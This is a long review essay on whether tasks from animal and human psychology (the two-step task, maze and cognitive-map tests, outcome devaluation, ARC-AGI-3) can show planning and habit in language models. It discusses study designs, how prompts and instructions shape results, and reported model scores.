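- The retrained route model started as a copy of the route model and practised on shortest-path problems in which it saw only a random walk of 10 to 50 steps.

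The wandering model seems to have switched methods as its walk got longer. After two or three steps, it always predicted a valid move, and it strongly tended to go back the way it came, which is always valid. Its accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps and recovered to over 96% beyond 30, by which time the tendency to turn back had almost disappeared. Baumgartner and colleagues think the model switched from a simple rule to a map once the walk had covered enough of the grid.

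They tested this by erasing the network's internal record of the compass directions at different layers, which are successive stages of its computation. The wandering model could not complete loops of 4 to 12 steps if they erased the directions in the early layers. It succeeded every time if they erased them at layer 8 of 12 or later, apparently because it had already turned the directions into a position on a map. Both route models recovered only gradually from one layer to the next, which suggests that these models kept adding up directions throughout.

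The difference did not show on the problems the route model had trained on, where it found the shortest path every time. On 5×5 grids, it solved only 3.6% of problems that required going straight from one edge to the other. The retrained route model solved 78% of them, although it still relied on directions in the same way. Tests on 4×4 grids alone might have suggested that the original route model had a map, which it apparently lacked.

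The wandering model learned to predict valid steps and never had to choose a route to a distant goal, so it isn't a clear example of planning either. It also differed from the route models in both its input and its required output, so the experiment can't show which of these led to the map. Results from a small network on 4×4 grids also may not hold for a large language model.

*Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, the 2024 work on rooms that look alike, found an even sharper separation between learning a layout and planning with it. Ordinary transformers, the kind of network used in language models, predicted the next observation on a random walk almost perfectly but failed badly at finding shortest paths. The researchers solved these problems consistently by extracting a map from a modified network and giving it to a separate path-finding program.

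In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's language model Llama-3-8B on 50,000 mazes of up to 10×10 cells and tested it on mazes of up to 20×20. Each maze had only one valid path. A model trained to give the path directly solved 19% of the test mazes. One trained to write out a search first, listing the possible moves from each cell and then tracing the path, solved up to 76.5%.

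Each side of a test maze was equally likely to be any length from 2 to 20, so about 22% of the test mazes (9/19 × 9/19) were no larger than those in training. The model that answered directly could have reached its 19% by solving most of these and almost no larger ones. Writing out the search let the other model solve mazes much larger than those in training.

Kim and colleagues call the written search a "cognitive map", but it is not one in Tolman's sense, because the prompt gave the model the size of the grid and the positions of the goal, walls and pits. The model had to learn only how to search a given layout. They also tried a version in which the model moved one step at a time and received a list of open neighbouring cells after each move. This looks more like running through a maze, but the prompt still gave the positions of the walls and pits.

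Models might score lower if they had to learn a maze by trial and error instead of reading about it, even if their ability to plan stayed the same. *Latent learning* (2025), named after the maze experiments, argues that a network can use past experiences more flexibly by retrieving them than by relying on what it stored in its weights. If that is right, a model might plan much better in a maze described in its prompt than in one it learned during training.

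### Is planning from a given map still planning?

Someone defending these tests could reply that planning requires knowledge of the environment, but not any particular way of getting it. People plan train journeys with maps they didn't draw, and in the Tower of London task they see the whole problem before they start.

This reply is right, and a supplied map also has an advantage. Tolman and his colleagues argued that the rats that missed the shortcut would probably have taken it with more training, so their failure might have been a failure to learn. Supplying the map largely removes that uncertainty, although a model can still misread it.

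The reply only helps if the text leaves the model something to work out. A paragraph that states where Path 6 leads tests little more than reading. SpatialBench's lists and the mazes of Kim and colleagues are better tests because they give the layout and leave the model to find the route. Gemini solves 86% of new 5×5 mazes from a list, which is good evidence that it can plan routes through small mazes in that format. The fall to 34% limits how broadly that conclusion applies but does not refute it.

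Conclusions about habit are harder to draw from a text version of the task. In the original revaluation experiments, people first learn which starting point is better, and a later change makes that preference wrong. A correct choice then shows that they can override or update what they learned. A model that reads the whole story in one prompt has made no rewarded choices in that maze, so it has no habit from the task to overcome. Its training may have given it other preferences, but the experimenter neither created nor measured them. A correct answer is therefore consistent with planning but does not distinguish model-based from model-free control. The written two-step task preserves more of this distinction because the model makes repeated choices and sees the reward for each one.

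Solving a maze described in text is not evidence of latent learning, because the model never had to learn the maze.

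## Do the instructions do the planning?

A written task can reveal the layout of a maze, and its instructions may also state the goal, the legal moves and even a method for choosing between them. Psychologists had already encountered this problem with people on the two-step task, where choices depend heavily on what the experimenter explains beforehand.

### People who know the structure and people who don't

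*Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the two-step task that people could start with almost no explanation. Two circles light up in the centre of a screen, and the person picks one with an arrow key. A circle on the left or right then lights up, and pressing its key sometimes turns it into a coin, which is worth money. Each central circle has its own side, which it leads to 80% of the time. For long stretches, one side gives a coin 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the better side changes. The experimenters did not explain any of this in advance, including what the keys did.

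The study included 204 people in Lisbon and New York, some of them with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or with mood and anxiety disorders. The main results come from 67 healthy volunteers, who each completed four sessions of 300 trials in one day. In the first session, they tended to repeat any choice that had just been rewarded, whether the trip had been common or rare, which is the model-free pattern. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 showed clear evidence of model-based control.

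The experimenters then explained to some of the volunteers how the task worked, but left them to decide what to do about it. Among those who had not been model-based, 21 of the 41 who heard the explanation became model-based in the fourth session, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not hear it. After the explanation, 15 of 41 people with OCD and 25 of 37 with mood and anxiety disorders also became model-based.

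Haste doesn't seem to explain the earlier sessions. When the experimenters forced another 20 volunteers to slow down, only 3 were model-based before the explanation. People had also learned some of the structure. In the first session, the 67 volunteers took about 399 milliseconds to press the side key after a common trip and 514 after a rare one, so they had begun to expect the usual side, but their choices did not yet reflect this. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* reports the same discrepancy in a more standard version of the task. People's cursor movements showed that they often knew which second-stage state was coming, but they did not use this knowledge when choosing. Using it would have earned them little in that version. In the version with circles, people with a stronger planner's pattern earned more, so the volunteers had a reason to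 plan.

Rats get no explanation of the task, so those that Miller and colleagues trained could only have acquired their planner's pattern of choices through long practice. But practice can move behavior either toward planning or away from it. Rats that press a lever for food usually start out goal-directed and become habitual, whereas the uninstructed volunteers started out model-free and a few became model-based. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because their task was harder to figure out and because its changing rewards kept model-free values from settling.

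### When a planner misunderstands the task

Better instructions can also remove choices that look like habit. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) report that people given more detailed instructions made primarily model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, an article about the work, they recall that an earlier experiment, meant to study habits, had produced results that neither model-based nor model-free control could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story.

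A 2018 poster by Feher da Silva and Hare gives an early report of the results, covering 45 people. Some read a story about spaceships and others read one about magic carpets, and both stories gave a reason for the rare trips. The median weight on model-based values was 0.79 in the spaceship group and 0.76 in the carpet group, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment by Daw and colleagues and 0.27 in a later experiment with 206 people. The chances of a rare trip and of a reward were the same as in the original, so the stories probably account for much of the increase.

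Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated planners with mistaken beliefs. One of them learned quickly from common trips, moving its estimate 80% of the way towards the latest result, but only 20% of the way after rare trips. Suppose both planets are worth 0.4 and this traveller takes ship X:

- If it finds treasure on a common trip, planet X rises to 0.88. Ship X is then worth 0.74 and ship Y 0.54, so the traveller strongly prefers to stay with ship X.
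- If it finds treasure on a rare trip, planet Y rises only to 0.52. Ship X is then worth 0.44 and ship Y 0.48, so the traveller only slightly prefers to switch.

Finding treasure makes this traveller more likely to repeat its choice, on average across both kinds of trip. The standard analysis classifies that effect as model-free influence, even though the traveller worked out the consequences every time.

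Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues doubt that muddled planning explains their volunteers' choices. The simulated planners responded differently to rewards after common and rare trips, whereas the volunteers showed no clear sign of doing so in the first session. Rewards also affected the volunteers' choices from the very first trials, before they could have formed much of a theory about the task. These are good reasons to think some human choices really are model-free, at least in an unfamiliar task. We can infer less from them about the original two-step task, as Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge.

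The story instructions may not work as well as they first seemed to. Other researchers gave them to 59 people and found the familiar mixture of model-based and model-free choices. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task made no meaningful difference. Instructions clearly affect how much people plan on this task, but it is uncertain whether good instructions can make them plan all the time.

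A language model's score is ambiguous in the same way. A model that misreads the prompt may look model-free even though it is computing consequences. If its score rises after a researcher rewrites the prompt, the model may have planned more or understood the task better.

### What a prompt tells the model

The written tasks usually tell a model more than the original subjects knew. The table compares four cases.

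| Subject | Goal | Structure | Legal actions | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat on the two-step task | Thirst supplies it | Learned from trials | Learned in training | None given |
| Volunteer before the explanation | Coins show when a choice wins money | Learned from trials | Learned by pressing keys | None given |
| Language model in CogBench | Collect as many treasures as possible | Each ship's name gives its usual planet | Two ships, then two aliens | None in the basic version |
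| GPT-4 in CogEval's search experiment | Find the shortest path, for example | The text lists the connections | The connections show the possible moves | A description of a search algorithm |

The CogBench prompt also includes a warning that the chance of finding treasure changes over time. It omits the fact that ships sometimes go to the wrong planet, but the log of earlier trips shows this. A model therefore starts with information that most of the uninstructed volunteers never used in 900 trials. The basic prompt still leaves some planning to the model, which has to estimate which planet is currently better and choose a ship accordingly.

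### Asking a model to think first

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether an additional instruction would make language models' behavior more model-based. They tried two kinds of prompt on five models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. In the chain-of-thought prompt, they asked the model to break the problem into smaller steps and reason through each. In the "take-a-step-back" prompt, they asked it to identify the key concepts and principles first, then reason from them. They didn't mention predicting where a ship would go in either prompt.

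Model-basedness rose by about 65% with the step-by-step prompt and by about 119% with the step-back prompt. A model that began at 1, the human average, would score about 1.65 with the first prompt and about 2.19 with the second.

The increases have at least two possible causes: the requests themselves and the extra space to write. In the basic version, a model had to answer with a single token. With either request, it could write up to 300 tokens and use them to work out the value of each ship. Both things changed at once, so the comparison with the basic version can't separate them. Comparing the two requests is more informative, because both allowed written reasoning of similar length. The step-back prompt raised model-basedness more, but it helped less on a separate test of reasoning about probabilities (3% against 9%), so it wasn't simply the better prompt. It may have led the models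 to think about how the ships and planets were connected. Because it asked for key concepts, it could also have led them to recall the experiment, if their training data described it. With only five models, either explanation is a guess.

Momennejad and colleagues went further by giving GPT-4 a paragraph describing one of two standard methods for searching a network. Breadth-first search visits every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes before backing up. The paragraph on depth-first search included a warning that it does not guarantee the shortest path.

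GPT-4 answered each version 30 times at each of three levels of randomness. Both descriptions helped it find short paths within a cluster and count the clusters in a network, though they helped less with counting at the highest level of randomness. GPT-4 had nearly always failed to find paths into a neighbouring cluster, and only the breadth-first description helped with these, slightly and only at the middle level of randomness. These paths require the most searching, so describing the method should have helped most on them if GPT-4 had lacked only the method. Apparently, it also had trouble keeping track of a search as it carried it out.

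A general request for reasoning also affected the models differently. On shortcut questions without teleportation, GPT-4's average rose from 0.56 to a perfect 1.00 and GPT-3.5's from 0.52 to 1.00. Claude 1's barely changed, and text-davinci-003's fell from 0.49 to 0.09. The averages may cover different mixes of questions, but the instruction's effect evidently depends on the model.

Such requests may matter less to newer models, which often reason in writing anyway.

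### Planning on request and planning unprompted

"Language models can plan" may mean that a model can carry out a search described to it, that it plans when asked to, or that it plans without being asked. Three possible prompts for CogEval's six-room maze illustrate these meanings. The first tells the model to list the rooms behind each door, then the rooms behind those, until it has found both chests, and then to take the door that leads to more money. The second asks it only to think about where each door leads before choosing. The third asks only which door it would take.

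A right answer to the detailed prompt shows that the model can carry out a search described to it. By the definition of planning used here, the model is still working out where its actions would lead. But the person who wrote the prompt recognised that the problem needed a search, chose the kind of search and decided when it should stop. Momennejad and colleagues point out that a sufficiently detailed prompt can make a language model run an algorithm much as a computer runs a program, and they prefer to describe language models as machines programmable in ordinary language. That description fits the detailed prompt. Success with such a prompt is useful to someone who already has a good procedure, but it doesn't show that the model would have come up with one.

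The request to think ahead leaves more of the planning to the model, which has to decide which consequences matter and how to compare them. If the model succeeds, it can plan when asked. The gains on CogBench are weaker evidence of this ability, because the prompts asked for reasoning in general and may have helped in other ways. Planning on request also doesn't show that a model would plan during a longer task, when nobody has told it that a choice needs thought.

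To show that a model plans without being told to, a test has to use something close to the bare question. GPT-4's high score on the basic version of CogBench might be such evidence, although GPT-4 may have been following a rule it had read about. Momennejad and colleagues deny only that language models can plan "out of the box", meaning without being told to, so the small gains from their search descriptions don't contradict them.

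### Experimenters instruct people too

A defender of the written tasks could object that this standard is stricter than the one for people. Daw and colleagues explained the general structure of the two-step task to participants beforehand. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, participants knew that trips were sometimes rare and that the rewards would change, and they had 25 practice trials before the 500 that counted. If psychologists can still measure planning in people after explaining the task, it seems unfair to disqualify a language model for reading an explanation.

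This is right about the goal, the structure and the legal actions. But Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues found that about half of the volunteers who heard the explanation still did not become model-based, so knowing the structure doesn't determine how a person will choose. An explained task can therefore still measure whether a subject uses what it knows, but not whether it can discover the structure, which the rats also had to do. A fair comparison between people and models would also give both the same information. CogBench did not quite do this, because its ships' names revealed their usual planets.

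The defender could add that following an instruction to plan may itself require planning. Telling a person who can't play chess to think three moves ahead won't help much, because they don't know what the moves lead to. A request to think ahead doesn't contain the right answer, so a model that gives it after such a request must have got it from somewhere else. This reply is good when the instruction is general, but it gets weaker as the instruction comes closer to stating the choice. A prompt that said to switch ships after treasure on a rare trip would produce the planner's pattern in any model that could follow a simple rule.

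### A test without rules or goals

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, goes to the other extreme. It is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out both the rules and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), planning and carrying out actions is only one of the four abilities the games are meant to test. The others are exploring, building a model of the environment, and setting goals.

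The score depends on how many actions a player takes. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the formula for each level is

(human actions / model actions)², with a maximum of 1.

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1% for the level, so a model that tries everything scores badly. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score.

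At launch, people had solved all 135 environments without instructions, and none of the leading models scored above 1%. Model scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on the standard setup, which gives every model the same minimal interface, and on adapted setups that use features designed by the model's developer.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
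| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The July results come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, except those for the adapted setup, which come from an OpenAI run that The Decoder also reported. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, Faisal (2026) reports the 100% score in *ARC Prize 2026*, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported the other two scores.

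The setups differ mostly in what they let a model remember. According to ARC Prize, the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. In July, the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. A model that works out a ten-move plan and then loses that reasoning may have to start again at every move. The standard score therefore depends on both how well a model plans and how well it preserves its plan in notes.

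The adapted setup does not seem to tell the model how to play, so its higher score does not come from planning supplied in the instructions. Custom software can supply such planning, however. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a setup built by hand for that environment, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

These results are strong evidence that recent models can learn unfamiliar games and play them efficiently without anyone explaining the rules or suggesting a strategy. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also found that it wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them, which looks a lot like building the model that model-based control requires.

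The overall score still doesn't measure planning directly, because a model can lose points through weakness in any of the four abilities. In *Schema* (2026), for example, a language model writes a program that predicts how a game works and has a separate interface for planning. When the researchers removed the planning interface on one level of one game, the program still passed all 252 checks of its predictions, but the model took 233 actions to finish instead of 65. If the human figure were 65, the model's score for the level would drop from 100% to about 8%, even though its program predicted the game just as well. A model that planned perfectly but got the rules wrong could also score 8%.

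A good result can also come from something other than a language model's planning. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a method that maps the states it has visited and systematically seeks out untried actions. It significantly outperformed the best language models on the games available at the time. The current scoring formula penalises wasted actions, so systematic exploration alone would now score lower.

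Experience with similar games may also help. Claude Opus 5's developers had seen the format of ARC-AGI-3 before they finished the model. The Decoder reports that on a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move. But it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. A model that guesses the rules in advance has less to explore, so its score rises whether or not it plans any better.

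The actions a player takes after understanding a game are better evidence of planning than the overall score, because the player already knows the rules. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) asked people to think aloud as they played, and counted their actions after they had recognised all the main mechanics of a level. People needed another 95.1 actions on average, while language models with supporting software needed 49.2. However, the software may partly explain the models' result, and the study recommends that future games require longer plans.

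## What do rewards and training mean for a language model?

Psychologists make sure that a subject wants a reward before they test how it pursues that reward. They keep rats hungry or thirsty, and they usually pay people. A language model doesn't eat, drink or spend money, so the rewards in an adapted task are treasures or dollars that exist only in the prompt. Models often choose as if they wanted these rewards, which may be enough when the question is only which room leads to the most money. Outcome devaluation requires more, because the experimenter has to change what the subject wants and then see whether its actions change too.

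### How a rat learns what food is worth

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reviews evidence that a change in hunger or thirst doesn't automatically change how much a rat values a food or drink when it performs actions such as lever pressing. In one experiment, hungry rats learned two actions, one that earned food pellets and one that earned liquid sucrose. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty. The rats performed the sucrose action more often only if they had already drunk the sucrose while thirsty.

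Hunger works similarly. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry pressed less when full only after they had eaten the food while full. Rats that had learned while full likewise pressed more when hungry only after they had eaten the food while hungry. Psychologists call this incentive learning. Burton and Balleine report the same pattern for rewards such as warmth and sex, although the evidence is mixed for food paired with illness.

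*On the origin of the reward function* describes the common assumption that evolution built into each species a tendency to seek what helps it survive. But some of the link between hunger and food seems to be learned. In experiments that Burton and Balleine cite, rat pups deprived of food did not look for it unless they had previously eaten while deprived.

A rat that knows a lever produces food can keep pressing it on a full stomach because it has not yet learned that the food is less enjoyable when it is full. Continued pressing therefore doesn't prove that the rat is acting from habit. Letting a rat eat as much of one food as it likes solves this problem, because the rat tastes the food while it is getting full. If it then presses less, it has combined knowledge of what the lever produces with a value it learned by eating.

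### Devaluation in one sentence

A written version of the test might look like this:

> The left lever gives gold coins and the right lever gives silver coins. You have pressed each lever ten times. Gold coins are now worthless, but silver coins have kept their value. Which lever do you press?

The answer is the right lever. To find it, a reader has to connect what each lever gives with what each coin is worth. This counts as planning, though it is very shallow. But the announcement about gold gives the reader a fact without changing what the reader needs, so someone with no interest in coins could answer correctly on behalf of someone who wants them. Incentive learning isn't involved either, because the reader doesn't have to try a gold coin to learn that it has lost its value.

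Success therefore depends mainly on understanding the text, and a wrong answer most likely means the model misread it. As with written revaluation, the task gives the model no habit to override.

Psychologists use announcements with people too. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026), 107 students pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which both added to their pay. After one or three days of training, an on-screen message announced a crisis and warned that one of the two would now reduce their pay. The students then pressed keys without receiving any rewards. Some kept pressing for the devalued item, which looks like habit. But students were more likely to do this if their later ratings of how pleasant the two items were suggested that they had misunderstood the announcement.

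Even with people, then, this kind of test partly measures whether they took in a sentence. Satiety may not fully devalue a snack either, because people who have eaten all they want know that nobody will make them eat the ones they win next, and they may keep pressing to save some for later. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments with snacks, habit-like pressing again depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

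The announcement at least changed something that mattered to the students, who could earn between €5 and €15 depending on their performance. An experimenter can also check separately whether a student has understood the announcement, because a student can rate gold as unpleasant and still press the practised key. An experimenter could ask a language model what gold is worth, but after a single prompt this is almost the same as asking which lever to press.

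### A closer analogue

To get closer to the rat experiment, an experimenter would have to change the reward's value through training and leave the change out of the prompt, which is one of the options in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* A full version could have four stages:

1. The experimenter uses reinforcement learning to train a model to obtain blue tokens with one tool and green tokens with another. Both tokens bring the same reward.
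2. The experimenter takes the tools away, makes two copies of the model and offers them tokens directly. Further training penalises one copy for accepting blue tokens and the other for accepting green ones.
3. Both copies get the tools back. Their weights are now fixed, the tools produce nothing, and the prompt does not mention the change.
4. The experimenter offers the tokens again to check that each copy refuses the right colour.

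A copy that predicts what each tool produces should avoid the tool that produced the token it now refuses. A copy that relies on stored values for the tools should use both as before. Unlike any two rats, the two copies would be identical until the second stage, which would make this a better experiment than the original in one respect.

The test would be imperfect because the model could pass without predicting what the tool produces. Training changes weights throughout a network, so a penalty for accepting blue tokens might also make the model avoid anything associated with blue, including the tool. This avoidance resembles the Pavlovian process that Balleine and colleagues suspected when their rats performed the action closest to the sucrose less often. Using several tools in a row might help distinguish avoidance from prediction.

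*Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which examines whether language models have anything like good and bad feelings, proposes another approach. The experimenter would "steer" a model by directly altering the activity inside its network while it moves through a maze. The steer would be slightly negative on ordinary path tiles, strongly positive on tiles marked Gold, and strongly negative on tiles marked Mold. The model would receive no feedback in words. The experimenter would then stop steering and see whether the model visited better tiles than models that had never been steered. If the experimenter reversed the steering, the model should seek Mold and avoid Gold.

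This proposal has the advantage that no sentence states which tile is good. *Do bots feel bad?* contrasts it with an experiment in which models learned to choose a door that led to images designed to be strongly preferred. Those images were still inputs to the model, whereas steering acts on its internal state. However, the reversal would count as devaluation only if it happened away from the maze, because if the experimenter reversed the steering while the model was choosing tiles, the model could relearn which moves to make.

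### Which training counts as practice?

Long training makes rats habitual in devaluation experiments, as Adams showed in 1982. Researchers expected the same of people, and an experiment with 31 participants seemed to confirm it. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through longer training (*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, 2018).

| Participants | What they worked to get or avoid | Shorter training | Longer training | Devaluation |
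|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding electric shocks | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | Disconnecting one of the shock machines |
| 72 | Avoiding loud noises | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | Removing one earpiece |
| 43 | Pictures of coins | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | Announcing a stock market crash |
| 64 | Chocolates and corn chips | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | Eating one snack until it lost its appeal |
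| 51 | Chocolates and popcorn | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | Eating one snack until it lost its appeal |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome. In the first, they cut their responses by 74% on the side where the shocks had stopped and by 2% on the other side. But longer training did not reliably make them less sensitive to devaluation, although the last two experiments closely followed the procedure of the small study that had found habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found no effect of longer training either.

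People may form habits in these experiments but override them when they have time to think. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, long practice biased people towards the practised behaviour when they responded within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone when they took 2.5 to 3 seconds. A few days may also be too short for a habit to form. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people needed 66 days on average to form one.

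It isn't clear what counts as practice for a language model. GPT-3 played 20 rounds of the two-step task in each of Binz and Schulz's simulations, which is less practice than most of the training in the table. If only those rounds count, the model has had little practice and should not have any habits yet. But its weights were trained on an enormous amount of text, which may have included many choices between options with different payoffs. If that training counts, the model has had far more practice than any rat, though none of it with the spaceships used in this task.

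A language model's training history also differs in kind from a rat's. An overtrained rat has pressed the same lever for the same food thousands of times, and the experimenter knows how often pressing produced food. Pretraining gives the model no such rewards, and reinforcement learning usually rewards answers to tasks unrelated to the levers and coins in the test.

Suppose a model chooses the left lever ten times, reads that gold is worthless, and chooses left again. In a rat this would look like habit, but a model may repeat itself because its prompt is full of repetition. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that weaker models sometimes got stuck in loops when a task required the same output many times. An experimenter could check for this by showing the model the same earlier choices without rewards. If it still chose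 left as often, reward would not explain its persistence.

It would be better to control how much practice the model gets by training copies of it on the same rewarded action for different lengths of time. The experimenter could then devalue the reward through separate training and test every copy. If only the copies with the most practice kept choosing the action after devaluation, the result would resemble Adams's. It would also be worth comparing one-word answers with answers that follow written reasoning, given how people respond under time pressure.

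### Does a preferred outcome make a model work harder?

Devaluation assumes that the subject works because it wants the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this assumption in seven language models. They first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices on average, so by this measure the models had consistent preferences.

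The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations. Each prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome it ranked high and once for one it ranked low. Three other language models judged the texts without knowing which outcome each text was written for.

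Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. But the models could write better when the prompt stressed how important it was to perform well, and the resulting text won 76.8% of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task, instead of "skilled", also helped, and that text won 61.2% of the time.

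This matters for written devaluation because a rat shows how much it wants food by how often it presses a lever, while a model asked to pick a lever only has to identify the better outcome, as models did when Zhou and Ackerman asked for their preferences. The model could pass the test consistently even if the outcome had no influence on how hard it worked.

Outcomes did make a difference in one case. When winning would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse texts than when no outcome was mentioned, and these won only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so training may make some outcomes affect effort. They did not test the most advanced models. A comparison with people would also be useful, since many might not write better essays when a stranger promises to fund a cause they prefer.

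### Effort, curiosity and learning from losses

A model may also fail to use abilities that it has. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly inaccurate. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres, and the model would reach 17 if it measured as well as it could, but it builds a tower of 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

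Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's capability by testing it on the parts of the task separately. All eight models measured a block more times when finding its height was the whole task than when they needed the height to build something. Most fell clearly short of full goal-directedness on the tower task. The capability estimate assumes that a model that has mastered the parts can combine them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* similarly warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability instead of a missing goal.

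Everitt and colleagues also encouraged one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to "really go for it", or discouraged it by saying that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The encouragement improved its performance, though not nearly to the level its abilities allowed, and the discouragement made it worse. The discouragement is rather like a verbal devaluation, since it tells the model that the result has no value. But it could also be an instruction to try less hard, so the drop in performance doesn't show that the model valued the result before.

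The study covers only goals stated in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. Rats have competing goals too, such as saving energy, but an experimenter can at least make them hungrier. In a language model, the reward in the prompt may compete with preferences from training that the experimenter knows nothing about.

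Differences in motivation are easier to see when subjects choose their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and guessed which ingredients to add and in what order. A surprise test at the end covered all six recipes. People earned nothing extra for learning recipes, but they tended to work through the potions anyway. They guessed correctly 40% of the time while learning and 64% on the test.

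GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse on the test, because they tended to find one recipe that worked and repeat it. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more like a person and got almost everything right on the test. Asking the models to reason first improved their scores during the game and somewhat reduced the drop between game and test for GPT-5 and Qwen3.

Molinaro and colleagues describe repeating a known recipe as exploiting an easy source of positive feedback. It's also a sensible strategy if success is all that matters. People seem to have wanted something else too, perhaps to satisfy their curiosity or avoid boredom. A person who has brewed the same potion twenty times may tire of it, much as a rat tires of a food. Some of the models showed no sign of tiring. Subjects that are equally able to plan can therefore respond differently to the same feedback because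 they have different goals.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five other models with 360 people whose pay depended partly on their scores. In one task, players chose repeatedly from four decks of cards. Two decks gave large rewards but even larger losses over time, while the other two gave smaller rewards but better results in the long run. All five language models outperformed people. In a mathematical model fitted to the choices, all five also had higher learning rates than people, and four put more weight on losses than people did.

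As in the written two-step task, the prompt listed every earlier choice and its result, so a model's "learning rate" only describes how its choices depended on that list. The greater weight on losses is an even odder description of the models, because only the people had money at stake. It describes which decks the models chose and is no evidence that losing points was unpleasant for them.

In another task, players sorted cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, which changed without warning after eight correct answers in a row. Most of the models made more errors by sticking to an old rule than errors of other kinds, while people made more of the other kinds. Even an excellent player will stick to the old rule briefly after almost every change, because a player can't know that the rule has changed until the old one fails, so the error alone doesn't show habit. Four of the five models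 gave more correct answers than people, so their pattern of errors probably reflects how few other mistakes they made.

### People work for points too

A defender of ported tasks could reply that people don't need to be hungry or play for real money to do these tasks either. In the coin experiment by de Wit and colleagues, participants collected pictures of coins, and only the two highest scorers won a prize, a pair of cinema tickets each. The people brewing potions learned recipes for no extra reward. If psychologists can study planning in people who work for points, a language model's lack of bodily needs shouldn't disqualify it.

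This is a good reply for most planning tasks, because a subject can work out where actions lead whether the reward is points or food. On the two-step task, a model only needs to try consistently to collect treasure. The reply is weaker for devaluation, which requires the subject to have practised an action. People who work for points practise the action before the points lose their value, but a model that reads a single prompt has had no such practice.

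The defender could rightly add that reinforcement learning gives models a history of reward. But Burton and Balleine distinguish two effects that an outcome can have on an animal. Reward, in their sense, strengthens the association between an action and its outcome, which allows the animal to act for that outcome. Reinforcement strengthens the association between a situation and a response, which produces habits. Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful answers more likely in similar situations, which sounds more like reinforcement, though a model might learn about outcomes as well. A devaluation experiment could help distinguish the two effects, provided it used an outcome that the model's training had rewarded.

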